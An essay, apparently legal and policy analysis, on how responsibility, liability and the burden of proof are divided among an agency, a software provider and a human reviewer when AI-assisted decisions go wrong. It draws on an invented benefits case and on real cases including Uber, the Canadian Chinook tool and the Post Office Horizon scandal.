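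These responsibilities also depend on one another. A police department cannot keep a first draft that Axon's software discards, so choosing a suitable system is part of the organisation's job. How much of the blame it deserves for a poor choice depends on what else it could have bought. A national benefits agency, unlike a small police department, can write its requirements into a tender.

### Bovens on assigning responsibility inside an organisation

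Assigning 65% of the responsibility to "the agency" does not settle which of its people should answer for what. *Public Accountability* (Bovens, 2005) describes four ways a court, parliament or other outside body can deal with this.

Under corporate accountability, the organisation answers as a single body. This suits the claimant, who does not have to find out which official accepted an inadequate log. But innocent people or taxpayers may end up paying a fine, and Bovens warns that a sanction may come too late. The organisation may not learn from it either, because organisations tend to put their other objectives ahead of outside norms.

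Under hierarchical accountability, the person at the top answers to the outside world and then deals with subordinates internally. Everyone knows whom to ask, but that person may know very little. Information reaches the top late or incomplete, and ministers have tended to answer only for matters they knew about and could influence. Bovens mentions Derek Lewis, who ran the British prison service and met almost all the targets in his contract. Lewis lost his job after a politically sensitive escape by IRA prisoners, while the minister above him stayed in office.

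Collective accountability allows an outside body to pick any member of an organisation and hold them responsible for what the whole organisation did. Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt. In the fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it would make a statistician who only processed data as responsible as a director who ordered secret accounts to be opened. It would also allow a tribunal to blame the caseworker for a purchasing decision made before she was hired. Bovens thinks it can work for small bodies whose members decide together, so it might suit the three managers whose votes launched the benefits system.

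Individual accountability, which judges each official by their own contribution, comes closest to dividing responsibility by control. In *The Quest for Responsibility*, Bovens considers it the most promising of the four models of accountability, but only if people have the chance to behave responsibly. Hierarchy and pressure to conform can take that chance away, so he wants officials to have ways to speak up or leave.

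Dividing responsibility by control also requires evidence that an agency may not have. An investigator would need to know who chose the log's fields, who set the caseload and who received warnings about either. An agency that records approvals badly may have recorded these choices badly too. Combining this approach with corporate accountability partly avoids the problem, because the claimant does not have to wait for an internal inquiry to establish which managers and staff were at fault.

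### The auditor's file

In financial auditing, both the person who signs and the firm are already responsible. An engagement partner leads the audit of a company's accounts and signs an opinion on them. The firm supplies the staff, methods and software, and runs a quality control system.

International Standard on Auditing 230, which Britain uses with some additions, requires an audit file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what significant professional judgements it made in reaching its conclusions. The file must also record who reviewed the work, when they did so and the extent of their review. A bare log would show who reviewed the work and when, but not the extent of the review. An oral explanation can clarify the file but does not adequately support the work on its own.

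The partner is responsible for the audit and the team's documentation, while the firm must have procedures for completing and keeping files. Under the international standards, a firm ordinarily has up to 60 days after the audit report to assemble the file, and keeps it for at least five years. The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, requires seven years. In 2024 it voted to cut its deadline for completing files from 45 days to 14, which leaves less time to improve the record afterwards.

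British regulators punished both KPMG and its engagement partner, Peter Meehan, over the audits of Carillion, a construction and services company that collapsed in January 2018. When the Financial Reporting Council inspected the 2016 audit, members of KPMG's team gave the inspectors false documents, including meeting minutes created after the event. In July 2022 a tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million for this. It fined Meehan £250,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years. The most junior of the accused received a severe reprimand but no fine. In October 2023 the regulator fined KPMG a further £21 million and Meehan £350,000 for failures in the Carillion audits themselves.

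The two sets of fines punished a false record and a bad judgement as separate wrongs, and the sanctions roughly matched each person's power. But a junior auditor who helps to create false minutes has done something wrong, and the tribunal did not accept his seniors' involvement as an excuse.

Auditing is a hard model for a benefits agency to copy. An audit partner signs a few opinions a year, each supported by weeks of work, and can refuse to sign without leaving forty cases waiting. The Carillion case also shows a weakness of documentation rules, since people who have not kept a proper record have a motive to invent one. KPMG found the false documents and reported them itself, so the regulator did not catch the deception simply by reading the file.

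### The senior manager's reasonable steps

British financial regulation goes further in dividing responsibility inside the firm. Every senior manager has a statement of their responsibilities, and most larger firms must also keep a map of how these fit together. To penalise a manager under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator has to prove that the firm committed a breach, that the manager was responsible for the activity in question, and that the manager failed to take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea in 2016.

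In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built and run by a supplier, Sabis, which belonged to the same parent group. Many customers could not use their accounts, and regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Abarca was responsible for checking Sabis, although he did not build the platform himself, and he had not done enough to make sure that TSB properly assessed whether Sabis was ready.

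The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its current approach to AI on 19 October 2026 in *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. By then, 86% of financial firms used AI, according to an FCA and Bank of England survey reported in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the FCA's document creates no new requirements and does not prescribe a single model. Firms are responsible for the AI they buy as well as the AI they build, including its outputs, so a bank cannot answer a complaint by referring the customer to its supplier.

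The FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their area, and to seek expert help where they need it. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) adds that human oversight should be meaningful, and that some firms had treated governance as something to add later. Staff at these firms had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge a decision. Some firms also had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. In November the regulator reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use AI agents, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports.

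The regulators have declined to create a senior manager role specifically for AI. They think the existing regime already provides for accountability, according to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects attention in many firms to fall on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology. That could leave a gap for human approvals, because the head of lending may control how many loans each member of staff approves per hour while the head of operations controls what the log stores. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says the FCA will expect a firm to explain who oversees its AI models from day to day and who is ultimately accountable. A firm would benefit from answering the same questions about its approval records.

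In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects. A manager who wants to know how much of a reviewer's judgement to record must work it out from the general duty to take reasonable steps. Personal exposure gives the manager a reason to find out, but also a reason to document their own diligence in papers such as minutes and policy reviews. Those papers might satisfy a regulator without helping a customer learn why they were refused a loan.

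### Dividing a loss of £100,000

In a worse version of the benefits case, the mistaken suspension lasts five months because the agency cannot tell what the caseworker saw and looks for the fault in the wrong place. With a stored copy of her screen, the agency would have found the fault in a day. The man loses his flat and his job, and a court values his loss at £100,000.

The court must first decide who contributed. Porter and colleagues recommend counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The missing warning, the ninety-second reviews and the approval were together enough to stop the man's money, and none would have stopped it alone. All three parties therefore count as causes, and the court can then compare their responsibility.

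The provider gets 20% of the responsibility because its summary dropped the warning and its software could not save the page. The agency gets 65% because it set the pace, bought the log without considering complaints and then failed to find the mistake for five months. The caseworker gets 15% because she had noticed the missing warnings before and told nobody, although she had a safe way to report them. These percentages are invented, and another judge might choose different ones.

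If all three are legally liable for the same damage, English law normally lets the man recover everything from any one of them. He will sue the agency, which has the money and is easy to identify. Data protection law does the same for organisations that share responsibility for unlawful processing, so that the injured person receives full compensation. The agency can then seek contributions from the others, and under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 a court decides what is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility for the damage.

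The agency recovers £20,000 from the provider. In theory it could also pursue the caseworker for £15,000, but employers seldom do this. She may not have the money, and pursuing her would probably make her colleagues very reluctant to approve anything. So the agency pays her share as well as its own.

| | Share of responsibility | Pays the claimant | Bears in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoriser | £15,000 | £0 | £0 |
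| Organisation | £65,000 | £100,000 | £80,000 |
| Provider | £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |

Even the £20,000 is uncertain. The 1978 Act lets the agency recover money from the provider only if the provider was also liable to the claimant, and a software company may owe no duty to someone it has never dealt with. Otherwise the agency must rely on its contract. Custers and colleagues describe a similar problem in aviation. A passenger can claim from the airline, which can then sue whoever caused the harm, but airlines rarely do so because litigation is expensive and can upset complicated business relationships.

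Custers and colleagues prefer each party to be liable only for its own share. That would be fairer to the agency, but the man would have to sue three defendants. If the provider had gone bankrupt and the caseworker could not pay, he would receive £65,000 and bear the remaining £35,000 himself. Custers and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and say that the cost of suing ten parties instead of one should not stand in the way of justice.

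*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) looks for a model in British asbestos cases. Workers who developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, had often breathed asbestos at several workplaces and could not prove which exposure caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable only in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. But many former employers had gone out of business, so their shares would have gone unpaid. Within three months Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma and allowed victims to recover in full from any one responsible employer. That history supports paying the victim in full first and then dividing the loss among the responsible parties.

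### What a contract can shift

A provider can reduce its share in advance through its contract with the agency. If the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees, and those are £8,000, the agency recovers £8,000 instead of £20,000 and bears the other £92,000. If the agency had promised to cover the provider against all claims by members of the public, it would bear the whole £100,000. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but they are less likely to help a large organisation whose own lawyers negotiated the contract.

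Dividing responsibility by control therefore predicts poorly who will pay, because that also depends on bargaining power. A limit on the provider's liability may be fair if the agency received a lower price in return. But a contract binds only the parties who signed it, so the agency cannot use the limit to pay the claimant less. The limit also doesn't change who dropped the warning from the summary, so it is still fair to ask the provider to explain the omission, even if it owes the agency only £8,000.

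The agency can also use the contract to gain control over the record. It might require the provider to save each page as displayed, give notice before changing how summaries work, and hand over the logs in a readable form when the contract ends. Model clauses for public buyers in the EU, updated in 2025, require suppliers of high-risk AI to build in automatic logging. An agency that negotiates over price but not logs has less reason to complain if the logs are poor.

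### Fixing the shares without the record

The most awkward objection is that dividing responsibility accurately requires the evidence whose absence caused the dispute. The court gave the provider 20% because it knew that the summary had dropped the warning. If the court had had only a bare log, it could not have ruled out that the warning had appeared on the screen and the caseworker had ignored it. It might then have assigned 40% to her, 55% to the agency and 5% to the provider.

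The uncertainty affects some parties much more than others. The claimant recovers £100,000 either way. The agency bears £80,000 on the first version of the facts and £95,000 on the second, assuming it never pursues its employee. Only the £15,000 between the agency and the provider is in doubt, and they are the two parties that could have arranged a better record. If the agency could have saved the page and chose not to, it seems fair for it to lose the £15,000. The difference is much more serious for the caseworker, because she could lose her job on the second version.

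When evidence is missing, Custers and colleagues would presume that everyone involved is liable unless they prove that they had no control at all. That is reasonable for the agency and the provider, but it would be harsh on the caseworker, who had a little control and could not prove how little. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, proposes a narrower principle for medical cases, under which gaps in the evidence may count against a party that controlled the information and failed to preserve it. Under this principle, the gaps would not count against the caseworker unless she had deleted something or left out what she could have recorded.

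A detailed record can make it much easier to divide responsibility, because people can compare the system's failures with the human's. According to Chiodo and colleagues, investigators of the 2018 Uber crash could establish that the car's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and then misclassified her for 4.1 seconds. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about the time a person needs to react. The driver had been looking down for several seconds.

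But more recording does not always make the shares of responsibility clearer. Chiodo and colleagues argue that a human's influence is fairly easy to identify when the machine finishes its work and the human makes one decision at the end. If the two exchange many questions and answers along the way, a record of the exchange shows more about how they reached the result, but the decisive step is harder to identify. An investigator of such a case might have to settle for rough shares, such as "mostly the agency", even with a complete record.

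### Whether anyone feels responsible for a share

People may also take less care when they know others share the responsibility. In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the apparent seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Similarly, the caseworker may assume that the provider tested the summaries, while the provider assumes that she will check them. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, warns that shared responsibility can become an "accountability vacuum" in which the parties deflect blame onto one another.

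The students, however, all had the same task, which nobody had assigned to any of them. Dividing responsibility by control gives the parties different tasks. The provider has to test whether summaries keep the warnings, a named manager has to make sure the log contains enough to answer a complaint, and the caseworker has to give honest reasons and report faults. If each is told their task before anything goes wrong, none of them can assume that another party is doing it.

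Before it launches the system, the agency can ask each manager, "Who would have to explain a missing copy of the caseworker's screen?" If the head of operations names the head of technology, and the head of technology names the provider, the agency still has to assign that responsibility to someone.

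## What a missing record proves, and against whom

If nobody at the benefits agency accepts that responsibility, the claimant's case may reach a court with only the bare log as evidence. His lawyer will argue that a caseworker who really examined the file would have left some trace of it. Doctors and nurses have a slogan for this argument, "not documented, not done". The argument can be sound, but only against someone who could have made the record.

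### What a missing note proves

An example with invented figures shows how the inference works. An agency's approval screen has a working box for notes, and its staff approve 1,000 suspensions. Audits of similar cases suggest that they review 70% of the suspensions carefully. They leave a note after 90% of careful reviews and 20% of careless ones.

| | Note | No note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 630 | 70 | 700 |
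| Careless review | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The claimant's file is one of the 310 without a note. Only 70 of those had a careful review, so the chance that his did falls from 70% to about 23%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

P(careful | no note) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 0.23

Without the box, none of the 1,000 files has a note, but 700 of them still had a careful review, so the chance that a given review was careful stays at 70%. The court learns nothing from the missing note, because it would be missing whether or not the caseworker had been careful.

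Many real systems fall in between. If staff have a box but only ninety seconds per case, perhaps 30% of careful reviewers use it and 10% of careless ones. Then 490 of the 760 files without a note had a careful review, so an empty box lowers the chance of a careful review only from 70% to 64%. Before drawing a conclusion from an empty box, a court therefore has to ask how often careful colleagues filled it in under the same pressure.

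Several missing notes can be no stronger evidence than one if they share a cause. Suppose a caseworker is either always careful or always careless, and the original figures apply. After two missing notes, the chance that she is careful would fall below 4%. But that calculation assumes that the notes are missing for unconnected reasons. If they are missing because the box did not work on her computer, every note after the first adds no evidence about whether she is careful.

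The maxim "not documented, not done" is sound only when applied to a person who could have made the record. A missing record proves nothing against an IPIC caseworker who accepted a recommendation on a screen with no field for reasons.

The missing box may still be evidence about the agency. If organisations that care about review usually keep better records, a court that learns how little this agency's log records might lower its estimate from 70% to, say, 60%. But the same reduction would apply to every approval the agency made, so it would give the court no reason to think worse of this caseworker than of her colleagues.

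Destroying a record is different from never making one, because someone who destroys evidence may know what it would have shown. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice removed the stones. The court told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. This kind of adverse inference makes sense when a person had a choice about that particular piece of evidence, but less sense when an agency deletes every screen copy after a week, including those that would have helped it. Similarly, under a rule in force since 2015, American federal courts can presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

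### Who should lose when nobody can tell

A court must still decide a case involving the agency that has no box. Claimants in civil cases normally have to show that their version of events is more likely than not. If there is a 70% chance that the review was careful, the claimant loses. Everyone else whose benefit the agency wrongly suspended loses for the same reason, including the 300 whose caseworkers barely looked at their cases.

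Suppose 1,000 people each lost £1,000, and the agency owes compensation only to the 300 whose cases were reviewed carelessly. With perfect records, it would pay £300,000. Without them, the total depends on which rule the court applies.

| Rule | Agency pays | Each of the 300 with a careless review gets | Each of the 700 with a careful review gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove carelessness | £0 | £0 | £0 |
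| Agency must prove care | £1,000,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Payment matches the probability | £300,000 | £300 | £300 |

Each of these rules gives many people the wrong amount, so a court or legislature cannot choose between them by probability and has to consider fairness and incentives. If claimants must prove carelessness, the agency would pay £300,000 more with better records, so it has a reason to keep the bare log. If the agency must prove care, it would pay £700,000 less with better records. Paying by probability produces the right total, but the agency would pay the same with or without better records, so it would have no reason to improve them.

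Making the agency prove that it took care therefore gives it the strongest reason to keep a record, which it can usually do more cheaply than anyone else. Under this rule the agency also overpays 700 people. That seems easier to accept than leaving 300 people with nothing, because the agency could have avoided overpaying by buying a better log, while the 300 could not have prevented their loss.

*Tort Liability under Uncertainty* (2001), by the legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein, argues that someone who wrongfully makes it harder for another person to prove a claim inflicts "evidential damage", a loss separate from the original injury. The claimant here lost both his benefit and the means of proving how he lost it. A court can move the burden of proof to the party that caused the evidential damage, or award compensation for the lost evidence itself. On the figures above, a 30% chance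 of winning £1,000 would be worth £300.

An adverse inference requires the court to think the missing evidence would have been bad for the agency. Evidential damage doesn't require this, so a judge could believe the caseworker was probably careful and still make the agency pay, because it is the reason nobody can check.

The doctrine applies only if the agency did something wrong, so the court must first find that the agency had a duty to make or keep the record. That duty is easy to find if the agency deleted evidence after receiving a complaint, but harder if it bought a standard product with three fields and the only guidance on the point was one sentence that used the word "should".

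English courts have reached a similar result without adopting the theory. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a man claimed that noise on the company's ships had damaged his hearing. The company had failed in its duty to measure the noise, so nobody knew how loud it had been. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes evidence hard to obtain runs the risk of adverse findings, and that judges should view the claimant's evidence generously. The company lost because it had never made the measurements, even though it had not destroyed anything, so the case is useful to someone suing over a bare log.

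### Unrecorded treatment in Germany

German medical law has turned "not documented, not done" into a presumption. As Cramer (2025) explains in *Urteil des BGH vom 05.12.2023*, section 630f of the Civil Code requires whoever provides treatment to record the essential measures and their results, including examinations, findings, therapies and consent. Under section 630h(3), if the provider did not record an essential measure that the patient medically needed, or did not keep the file, the court presumes that the measure did not take place.

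The rule fits the probability example well. The person treating the patient has a file to write in and a duty to use it. The presumption covers only steps so important that a careful doctor would normally record them. It applies mainly to the party that promised the treatment, often a hospital rather than an employed doctor. The hospital can rebut it with other evidence, such as a nurse's testimony.

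Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), has kept the presumption narrow. Its *Beweiserleichterung zu Gunsten des Patienten im Arzthaftungsprozess* (2019) concerned a surgeon who replaced a patient's orthopaedic boot with a plaster cast and recorded nothing about the state of the foot. The patient, who developed a chronic pain syndrome, said the whole foot had been painful and swollen, and that the surgeon had put on a closed cast when he should have cut it open. The surgeon denied both. A regional appeal court accepted the patient's description of the foot because the surgeon had not recorded his own.

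The BGH overturned that decision. A missing record supports the presumption that the doctor did not take the unrecorded measure, but it does not normally prove that the omission caused the injury, and it does not prove the patient's account of a medical finding. If a doctor failed to obtain or preserve a finding, a court may infer that the finding would have called for action, but only if such a finding was sufficiently probable.

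The appeal court had also disregarded the surgeon's notes from later visits, although a medical expert thought those notes, if accurate, ruled out the patient's story. The appeal court reasoned that one important gap had discredited the whole file, but the BGH said that no such rule exists.

If the same limits applied in the benefits case, a court could presume that nobody checked whether the earnings belonged to the claimant, but he would still have to show that a check would have saved his benefit. That would be easy if the system's full output contained a warning about the match, but difficult if nothing in the file looked wrong.

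In law, an existing record proves less than a missing one. In the BGH's *Geburtsschaden* (2023), a midwife had failed for hours to react to an alarming trace of a baby's heartbeat, and the baby suffered permanent brain damage. Her notes recorded that she had shown the trace to a junior doctor at 19:10, at least half an hour before he came to the delivery room and acted on it. He could not remember whether she had. The appeal court treated her note as true unless the doctors could disprove it.

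The BGH held that this was also a mistake. A judge may generally believe a proper paper record that was made promptly and shows no sign of tampering or contradiction. But the opposing party need only raise lasting doubt about the record, and section 630h(3) does not create a presumption that recorded measures took place. The midwife's note lacked the necessary weight if the court could not rule out that she wrote it to reduce her own liability. A caseworker's tick beside "I have reviewed this case in full" deserves similar caution, because both she and the agency that wrote the sentence benefit from the tick.

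An honest record can also lose its value as evidence because of the software it is kept in. In a 2021 case described by the legal publisher IWW, a patient and his eye doctor disagreed about whether she had dilated his pupil during an examination. Her electronic file said she had, but the software let users change entries without marking the change, so the BGH gave the entry no weight as evidence of the dilation. Part of the court's reasoning, according to the insurer HDI (2023), was that electronic records carry a risk of accidental deletion that paper ones do not. HDI also warns about staff typing medical information into free-text fields meant for tasks such as organising appointments, since these fields may not be protected against later changes.

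The eye doctor may well have examined the patient properly and recorded the examination at once. She lost the benefit of her note because the software she had bought from a company was defective. An authoriser who types honest reasons into an editable field faces the same risk, although her employer usually chose the software.

### Uber's human reviewers

Data protection law can place the burden of proof on an organisation without any special rule about missing records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to comply with its principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. Under Dutch law, whoever asserts a fact must normally prove it. Zwenne (2023), in *Collectieve acties over de Avg & UAvg*, quotes a March 2023 ruling in which the Amsterdam District Court held that the GDPR departs from this rule. Facebook had to prove that it had properly informed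 its users, and the court noted that Facebook held most of the relevant facts.

Three weeks later, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a claim by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so the claim depended largely on whether a person had really made the decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber said that software detected signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Uber's internal protocols required the two to look at other facts as well.

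The court held that, for three of the drivers, Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or asked for their side of the story. The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which nobody disputed, and the court thought the interview made real human involvement sufficiently plausible.

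The protocols were not enough because they described what Uber's staff were supposed to do. An interview was enough, even though it is not a record of anyone's reasoning. The driver could also have contradicted Uber if the interview had not happened, which would not have been possible with an entry in Uber's own system.

Summaries of the ruling differ on what the court decided. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court reports that the court found the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", as if it had established what went on in the risk team. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber failed to show more than a symbolic act, but then that every case involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts the outcome for the three successful drivers. The difference matters because a company can fail to prove that a review was meaningful even when it was. Uber's employees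 may have thought hard about all four drivers, but Uber lost three of the cases because it could not show that they had.

In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court limited the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. A company that proves meaningful human review therefore doesn't have to explain that logic, even if the decision relied mostly on software. Metikoš criticises this result and would extend the right to decisions in which an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role. Under that ruling, if the court had applied a weak test of human involvement, the drivers would have lost both their objection to the deactivations and their best means of understanding them.

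According to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*, the district court held Uber liable in October 2023 for nearly €600,000 in penalties for not properly explaining two of the dismissals. The penalties had built up at €4,000 a day.

The much larger fine of almost €825 million in 2026 rests on different facts. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL, explains that the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. The finding concerned how Uber made these decisions, so it does not show what a regulator would do about a genuine review that was badly recorded.

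The burden on the organisation has limits in this field too. An organisation's failure to meet it does not prove that the drivers were innocent of fraud. The EU's Court of Justice also requires people claiming compensation under the GDPR to prove that they suffered damage and that the breach caused it. The benefits claimant could rely on the agency's duty to demonstrate compliance to establish that his suspension counted as solely automated, but he would still need evidence of the damage it caused him.

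### A Canadian visa refusal and the deleted notes

When Canadian courts review an official's decision, by contrast, they presume that the official considered all the evidence, and the person challenging the decision has to show otherwise.

The immigration department's Chinook tool made this presumption harder to maintain. Chinook, developed in 2018, is spreadsheet software that arranges information from visa applications in columns and offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt. Each day the department deleted the material Chinook had generated, including the officers' working notes.

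In *Mehrara* (2024), Canada's Federal Court reviewed the refusal of a study permit to Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who wanted to take a management degree in Canada and bring her son. The officer, who used Chinook, doubted that she would go home afterwards. Her lawyers argued that Chinook's summaries made it more likely that the officer had not looked at everything. They asked the court to stop presuming that an officer had considered all the evidence whenever the officer had used Chinook. They had not applied for an order to produce the missing material, because there was nothing left to produce.

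Justice Battista kept the presumption. Without it, he reasoned, officials would have to list and analyse every piece of evidence before them. An applicant can still rebut it, without the official's whole file, by showing that the written reasons fail to deal with something important. He regarded the working notes as reminders that the final reasons replace, and thought an officer's passing thoughts were marginally relevant at most. He gave no weight to the lawyers' estimate of how little time the officer had for the application, because it rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed.

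He nevertheless set the refusal aside because of the reasons the officer gave. The officer had written that Mehrara's ties to Iran were weaker because she was travelling with her child, but didn't explain why this outweighed the fact that her husband was staying behind. The officer also doubted that the degree was a logical step in her career, although Mehrara had explained in detail that she used to run a production business, which had stopped during the pandemic, and needed management skills to start another. A different officer had to decide the application again.

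This approach gives a quick remedy to someone whose refusal is badly reasoned. The court did not have to find out whether the officer had been careless, so the deleted notes did not matter. But an officer who studies the file and one who picks a plausible template can leave the same text behind. Working notes might be among the best evidence of which the officer did, even if they are irrelevant to whether the final reasons make sense.

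An applicant who faces well-written reasons will find them difficult to challenge. In *Raja*, the Federal Court (2023) had rejected a similar complaint about Chinook from a restaurant owner who wanted a work permit and had no evidence connecting the tool to any unfairness in his case. If the department deletes Chinook's material every day, most applicants would probably struggle to find such evidence.

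Justice Battista seems to have recognised the problem, warning that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the record might be incomplete in another case, particularly if the software had flagged the applicant as a risk. No such flag appeared in Mehrara's file. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, concludes that court review is a poor way to learn how governments use these tools, and recommends access-to-information requests and new legislation instead.

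Uber and the Canadian government both relied on human review that outsiders could not inspect. Uber lost because it had to show that the review was meaningful. In the Canadian case, the court presumed that the officer had considered the matter carefully, and the government lost only because of what she wrote. That presumption is reasonable when an official gives real reasons, but it would be much less reasonable for a bare log, because the court would have nothing to test it against.

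### Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with missing evidence when a defective product, including software, injures someone. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they need not show that the manufacturer was careless.

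Articles 9 and 10 make the claimant's case easier to prove. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for example because the technology is very complex. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

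A provider cannot disclose a record that never existed, so the presumption about non-disclosure may not help someone injured by a system with a poor log. But under Article 10, a product is also presumed defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's recitals give the example of a product that lacks the logging functions the law requires. Once the AI Act's postponed logging rules take effect, claimants could rely on a breach of them to trigger this presumption.

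Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software omits a warning from its summary, a doctor approves the wrong treatment, and the patient is injured. The patient could sue the software company and demand its test results. The directive would do little to help the patient sue the hospital, because it makes manufacturers, importers and some other suppliers liable, not organisations that only use a product. It would also do little for a man who lost only his benefit payments, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss.

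The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have let claimants seek evidence from organisations using high-risk AI as well. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims against a deploying organisation still depend largely on national rules and data protection law.

### Horizon and the computer that was presumed right

A presumption that a computer system worked properly can also count against the person who used it. English law once required anyone who relied on a computer record in court to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, after the Law Commission argued that it served no useful purpose. Criminal courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless someone produces evidence that it was not, in which case the prosecution must prove that it was.

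The sub-postmasters in the Post Office scandal ran local branches and used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated it as real. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. To rebut the presumption that the system was working properly, defendants needed evidence of faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Seema Misra, who went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, had asked for more of that evidence before her trial.

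In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's data remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. English courts had by then accepted Horizon's figures as evidence against sub-postmasters. A German court, by contrast, would have given a doctor no credit for a medical entry that someone could alter unnoticed.

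The sub-postmasters also had to approve accounts they could not check. They could not carry on trading until they did, and Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, for a shortfall of about £26,000. In 2007 the judge held that Castleton had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them. He could not, and the costs of the case bankrupted him. Under a similar rule, a caseworker's click on "approve" to clear her queue could be treated as proof of a review she had no time to carry out.

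The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament quashed most of the rest in May 2024. Reform of the presumption has been slower. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it in criminal cases, and suggested that any change exclude everyday material such as text messages and photographs. The call for evidence closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the law.

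The presumption that a computer was working properly saved effort, because most computers work most of the time. But a court needs to know how often the particular system reports a shortfall when no money is missing, and the defendant is the person least able to find out. The same applies to an approval log that records a caseworker as having a file open for four seconds. The agency should show that the timer works before it uses that entry against her.

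### Presumptions against a person

In the agency where everyone has a working box, 310 approvals have no note. If a court makes the agency pay each of the 310 claimants £1,000, the agency overpays by £70,000, because 70 of the reviews were careful. It can treat that as a cost of keeping poor records and spread it across its budget. If the agency uses the same presumption to discipline the caseworkers, it punishes people for those 70 careful reviews, and a caseworker who loses her job bears the whole loss herself.

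The arguments from incentives and access to evidence, which support placing the burden of proof on the agency, also count against placing it on the caseworker. A burden on the agency encourages it to buy a better log, while a burden on the caseworker encourages her to write notes that will look good later and does nothing to improve the log. The agency can look up who had permission to refuse and how many cases were waiting, so a caseworker who had to prove her innocence would need information held by the agency accusing her.

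Employment law in Britain already gives her some protection. An employer that dismisses someone for misconduct must genuinely believe they did it and have reasonable grounds for that belief after a reasonable investigation. An empty record is not a reasonable ground if the agency never gave her a field to fill in. Even if it did, the investigator should find out whether the field worked, how often her colleagues used it and how much time she had.

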